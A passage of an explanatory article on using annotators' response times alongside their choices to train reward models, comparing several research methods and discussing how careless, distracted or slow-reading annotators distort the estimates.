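|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 70% | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| Strongly prefer B | 30% | −2 | 1.8% | 0.48 |
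| Everyone | 100% | −0.25 on average | 51.7% | 0.79 |

A wins 51.7% of the choices, so a reward model trained on them would score A slightly higher, even though the average preference favours B. Collecting more choices wouldn't correct this. Dividing everyone's mean choice (0.034) by everyone's mean time (0.79) gives 0.04, which still favours A, because the ratio works only for people who share the same strength of preference.

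Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a way to recover the average even if every answer comes from a different anonymous person. They multiply each choice by a weight that depends on how long it took, then average the results. They prove that this gives the right average for any mixture of preferences, provided that everyone has the same threshold. For a threshold of 1, their formula gives these weights:

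| Response time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

An answer given after 0.1 units of time counts as much as nine answers given after 0.5 units. In the example, the people who prefer B give more of the fast answers, so they pull the average below zero.

A developer wouldn't know the threshold that the formula requires, so Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest answers. In the model, a person with a high threshold almost never answers very quickly, even if their preference is fairly strong, so the frequency of very quick answers indicates how high the threshold is.

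In their simulations, the error of the choice-only method stopped shrinking after a certain amount of data, while the error of their method, which also used response times, kept falling. They also tested both methods on real choices that 98 people had made between a smaller sum today and $10 later. They used up to 5,000 anonymized answers to estimate how the average person traded money against delay. On a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, the choice-only estimate levelled off at about 0.994 and the estimate using response times reached 0.998. The benchmark was the average of estimates made from each person's own choices. Those choices reflect caution as well as preference, so the benchmark wasn't a pure measure of what people wanted.

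Even a perfect estimate of the average wouldn't settle which response a company should favour, because whether a minority who care a lot should outweigh a majority who care a little is an ethical question. Also, the model's "strength" is only the speed at which evidence builds up in someone's mind. An annotator may spot a spelling mistake at once and always pick the other response without caring much about spelling.

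### Learning from one answer per comparison

A reward model has to learn from many different comparisons, most of which each annotator sees only once. *Preference Learning with Response Time*, by Ayush Sawarni and colleagues, describes a method for this situation. The method first makes rough estimates of the strength of preference and the response time for each comparison. It then adjusts the recorded choice according to whether the annotator was faster or slower than expected.

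Suppose the guesses are a strength of 2 and a time of 0.5, and the annotator picks A. The method counts the choice as 1.4 instead of 1 if they answer after 0.3, and as 0.6 if they answer after 0.7. The researchers designed this adjustment so that small errors in the rough guesses have very little effect on the final reward model.

In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons, adding response times cut the mean squared error of the estimated rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 when the threshold was low, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when it was high. Decisions improved less. When the reward model chose between new pairs of options, the reward it lost through wrong choices fell by about 15% with the low threshold and 18% with the high one.

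Another test used simulated responses to a public collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images. An existing scoring model supplied the preferences, and the drift-diffusion model generated the choices and response times. A method built on the drift-diffusion model should do well on such data, so this test is weak evidence about people.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, wanted a model to learn a new person's preferences from a few examples in its input, without further training. They prove that a simplified transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can't do this reliably for everyone from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Using the ratio of choice to response time removes this limitation.

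They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on simulated choices. When a new person's preferences were unlike any in training, adding response times raised the model's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5%. For people similar to those in training, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

Sun and colleagues then used real data from 42 people who had chosen between pairs of foods. Given 16 example choices from people it hadn't been trained on, the model predicted further choices correctly 70.5% of the time with response times and 63.1% without them. With only four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%. Choosing between foods takes little reading, though, and the participants had already rated every food.

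### Comparing an annotator only with themselves

People read and click at different speeds, so an answer that is fast for one annotator may be slow for another. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore compare times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one annotator about texts of similar length. They rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give the faster ones larger differences in reward.

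For example, if one annotator takes 8, 15 and 40 seconds over three similar comparisons, the first preference should be the strongest and the third the weakest. The method doesn't assume that the first is five times as strong as the third. If a group contains only one comparison, there is nothing to rank, so the method reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tried this on small simulated datasets in which some groups answered much faster than others. When the drift-diffusion model generated the answers, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, against 76.3% for Bradley–Terry, which doesn't use response times. When they ranked everyone's times together, accuracy dropped to 69.9%.

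They then trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI responses. They tried several ways of ranking the comparisons by strength, and tested the results on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models:

| How they ranked the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| At random | 47.7% |
| By response time | 47.2% |
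| By the strength annotators stated | 53.2% |
| By agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |

Real response times did no better than random numbers, and both made the reward model worse. On new comparisons from MultiPref, response times and random rankings were again almost level, at 72.4% and 72.2%. Both beat the main Bradley–Terry model there (70.9%), but a Bradley–Terry model with less training beat both (74.2%). Ranking by agreement improved the benchmark score by three points, so the method itself can work.

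Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were too crude, because they included the time annotators spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stating how strong their preference was and justifying it. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that excluding those tasks from the recorded times would have helped.

The four projects differ in how much their results say about real annotators:

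| Source | Simulated data | Data from people |
|---|---|---|
| *Preference Learning with Response Time* | All choices and times, including those about real images | None |
| Echenique and colleagues | Choices from people with varied preferences | Choices between money now and later |
| Sun and colleagues | Choices from familiar and unfamiliar kinds of people | Choices between foods |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Small sets of comparisons with groups of different speeds | Comparisons of AI responses |

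Times from people improved the results for money and food. In the only test with people comparing AI responses, they didn't.

### When a careless click counts as a strong preference

All four methods treat a faster answer as a sign of a stronger preference. But *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read the responses they were comparing, suggests flagging answers that follow abnormally fast reading as possibly low-quality. If an annotator chose between two 300-word responses after four seconds, a developer who followed this suggestion might discard the answer, while ResponseRank would probably rank it among that annotator's strongest preferences.

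The ratio shows how large the mistake can be. Take two annotators who prefer A equally strongly, one careful and one careless, and a developer who assumes that both have a threshold of 1:

| Annotator | True strength (*v*) | True threshold (*b*) | Strength estimated from choices alone (*bv*) | Strength estimated from choices and times (*v*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Careless | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

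Using response times makes the careless annotator's preference count 3.3 times too strongly, which is eleven times as much as it counts with choices alone. Choices alone underestimate the preference because the careless annotator often picks the wrong response and so seems to prefer the right one only weakly, but this also limits the damage that their carelessness can do.

An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading it does more harm on average than one who clicks at random. Random clicks are fast too, but the votes for A and B cancel out over many comparisons. The choices of the annotator who picks by length are consistent and very fast, so the ratio implies an extremely strong preference for length. A reward model that learned this preference would favour long-winded responses.

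The methods vary in how they handle differences in annotators' caution. Sawarni and colleagues note that a developer who doesn't know the threshold can still learn every reward divided by it. This is enough if everyone has the same threshold, because dividing all rewards by the same number preserves their order. If thresholds differ, careless annotators' preferences shrink less than everyone else's because their thresholds are lower.

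Sun and colleagues fix the threshold at one half. This is fairly safe when the model adapts to a single new person, because that person's caution multiplies all their preferences by the same factor and doesn't change which option they would pick. The risk returns when the method averages answers from several people who share tastes but differ in caution.

Echenique and colleagues find that when thresholds differ between people, their method's estimate of the common threshold falls, with enough data, to the lowest threshold in the group. This happens because the estimate depends on the fastest answers, and the least careful people give most of those.

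In a hypothetical set of 5,000 answers, everyone prefers A with a strength of 1. One person in ten is careless, with a threshold of 0.3, and the rest are careful, with a threshold of 1. The formula would put the common threshold at about 0.31, which would give almost no weight to anyone who takes as long as a careful person normally does. The estimated average preference would be about 0.1 instead of 1, and more than nine tenths of that estimate would come from the careless tenth.

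The error is small if thresholds vary little. Otherwise, Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as each type of task or pool of annotators. But careless and careful people can work in the same pool on the same task. To separate them, the developer would need to know which answers came from the same person, and a main attraction of this method is that developers don't need that information.

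ResponseRank compares each annotator's response times only with their own, so it handles carelessness best when the annotator is always careless. It doesn't help when an annotator becomes careless during the day, because the answers they click through will rank above the ones they thought about. Grouping answers by session, which Kaufmann and colleagues mention as an option, would help only if each session were short enough for the annotator's attention to stay constant.

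### Reading time and distraction

Annotators spend much of their time on a comparison reading. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word responses take two and a half minutes to read, while the decision afterwards may take a few seconds. A 10% error in the estimated reading time would be 15 seconds, which could be longer than the decision.

Including reading time in response times makes preferences look weaker, especially strong ones. With a threshold of 1, preferences of strength 2 and 0.5 have true ratios of 2 and 0.5. If reading adds one unit of time to every answer, the ratios fall to 0.65 and 0.24, so the first preference looks less than three times as strong as the second, rather than four times.

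Echenique and colleagues show that even a constant reading time makes their original estimate of the threshold grow without limit as they add data. Their corrected formula also estimates the reading time, but assumes it is the same for everyone on every comparison. For longer texts, they suggest adding length to the features that determine the strength of preference. This doesn't quite fit, because anything that changes the strength also makes one response more attractive, whereas a long text slows the annotator down whichever response they prefer.

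Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in the assumed reading time have little effect on their method. They also note that reading time may depend on the text, in which case treating it as a constant could cause large errors. ResponseRank avoids estimating reading time by comparing only texts of similar length, using eight length bands for MultiPref. But texts of equal length, such as a recipe and a mathematical proof, can differ greatly in difficulty.

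Reading and deciding may also overlap. An annotator who finds a dangerous error in the first line of a response may decide before reading the rest.

Distraction has the opposite effect from carelessness and makes preferences look too weak. If an annotator normally takes ten seconds but spends ten minutes on one comparison in twenty because of a phone call, their mean time rises to almost 40 seconds. The ratio would then make all their preferences look about four times too weak. Methods that use individual times are less affected. Echenique and colleagues give very slow answers almost no weight, so the annotator effectively loses only the interrupted answer. ResponseRank uses only the order of the times, so a ten-minute answer counts the same as any other slowest answer in its group. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in part of their analysis.

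None of these safeguards works against fast, careless answers. A developer can easily cap long response times, since hardly anyone needs ten minutes to choose between two short replies. But removing every very fast answer would also remove the clear preferences that the methods are meant to find.

### Data that could separate the causes

Repeating some comparisons without warning would help developers tell strong preferences from low thresholds. To answer as fast as the careless annotator in the table, a careful annotator would need a preference so strong that they would make the same choice practically every time, while the careless annotator would do so in only 54% of repeats. With enough repeats, a developer could estimate each annotator's threshold instead of assuming they all share one.

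Repeating comparisons would not expose an annotator who always picks the longer response, since their answers would stay the same. To catch this, the developer could include comparisons in which the longer response is plainly worse, for example because it gets a simple fact wrong.

Developers can also plant related questions without knowing the right answer to any of them. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), annotators judged whether an AI agent should look up fresh information or answer directly after three different gaps since the earlier conversation. An annotator could reasonably prefer either, but someone who wants a fresh search after a short gap should still want one after a long gap. The researchers removed submissions from people who seemed to answer at random or without understanding the task. A person guessing at random would contradict themselves on half of the conversations,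 while someone who always chose the fresh search would never contradict themselves.

Response length offers another way to check whether annotators are reading. Someone who reads both responses should take much longer over 600 words than over 50, so an annotator who spends about eight seconds on each comparison, long or short, is probably not reading the long ones. A single fast answer to a long comparison is weaker evidence, because the annotator might have seen a decisive flaw at the start.

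Together, these checks give different results for three annotators who all answer quickly:

| Annotator | Same choice on a repeat | Planted comparison with a worse, longer response | Time rises with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, with strong preferences | Almost always | Picks the shorter one | Yes |
| Pays little attention | Slightly more often than chance | Often wrong | Hardly |
| Always picks the longer response | Always | Wrong every time | No |

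More detailed records of reading would also help. If the software recorded when an annotator reached the end of the second response, the developer could time the decision from that point. The records would also show which answers came from people who never opened or scrolled through one of the responses. *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests adding comprehension questions about the later parts of responses to encourage people to finish reading.

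Developers would also have to be careful about telling annotators how they use response times. If annotators knew that fast answers counted for more, those who wanted to influence the model would have a reason to hurry.
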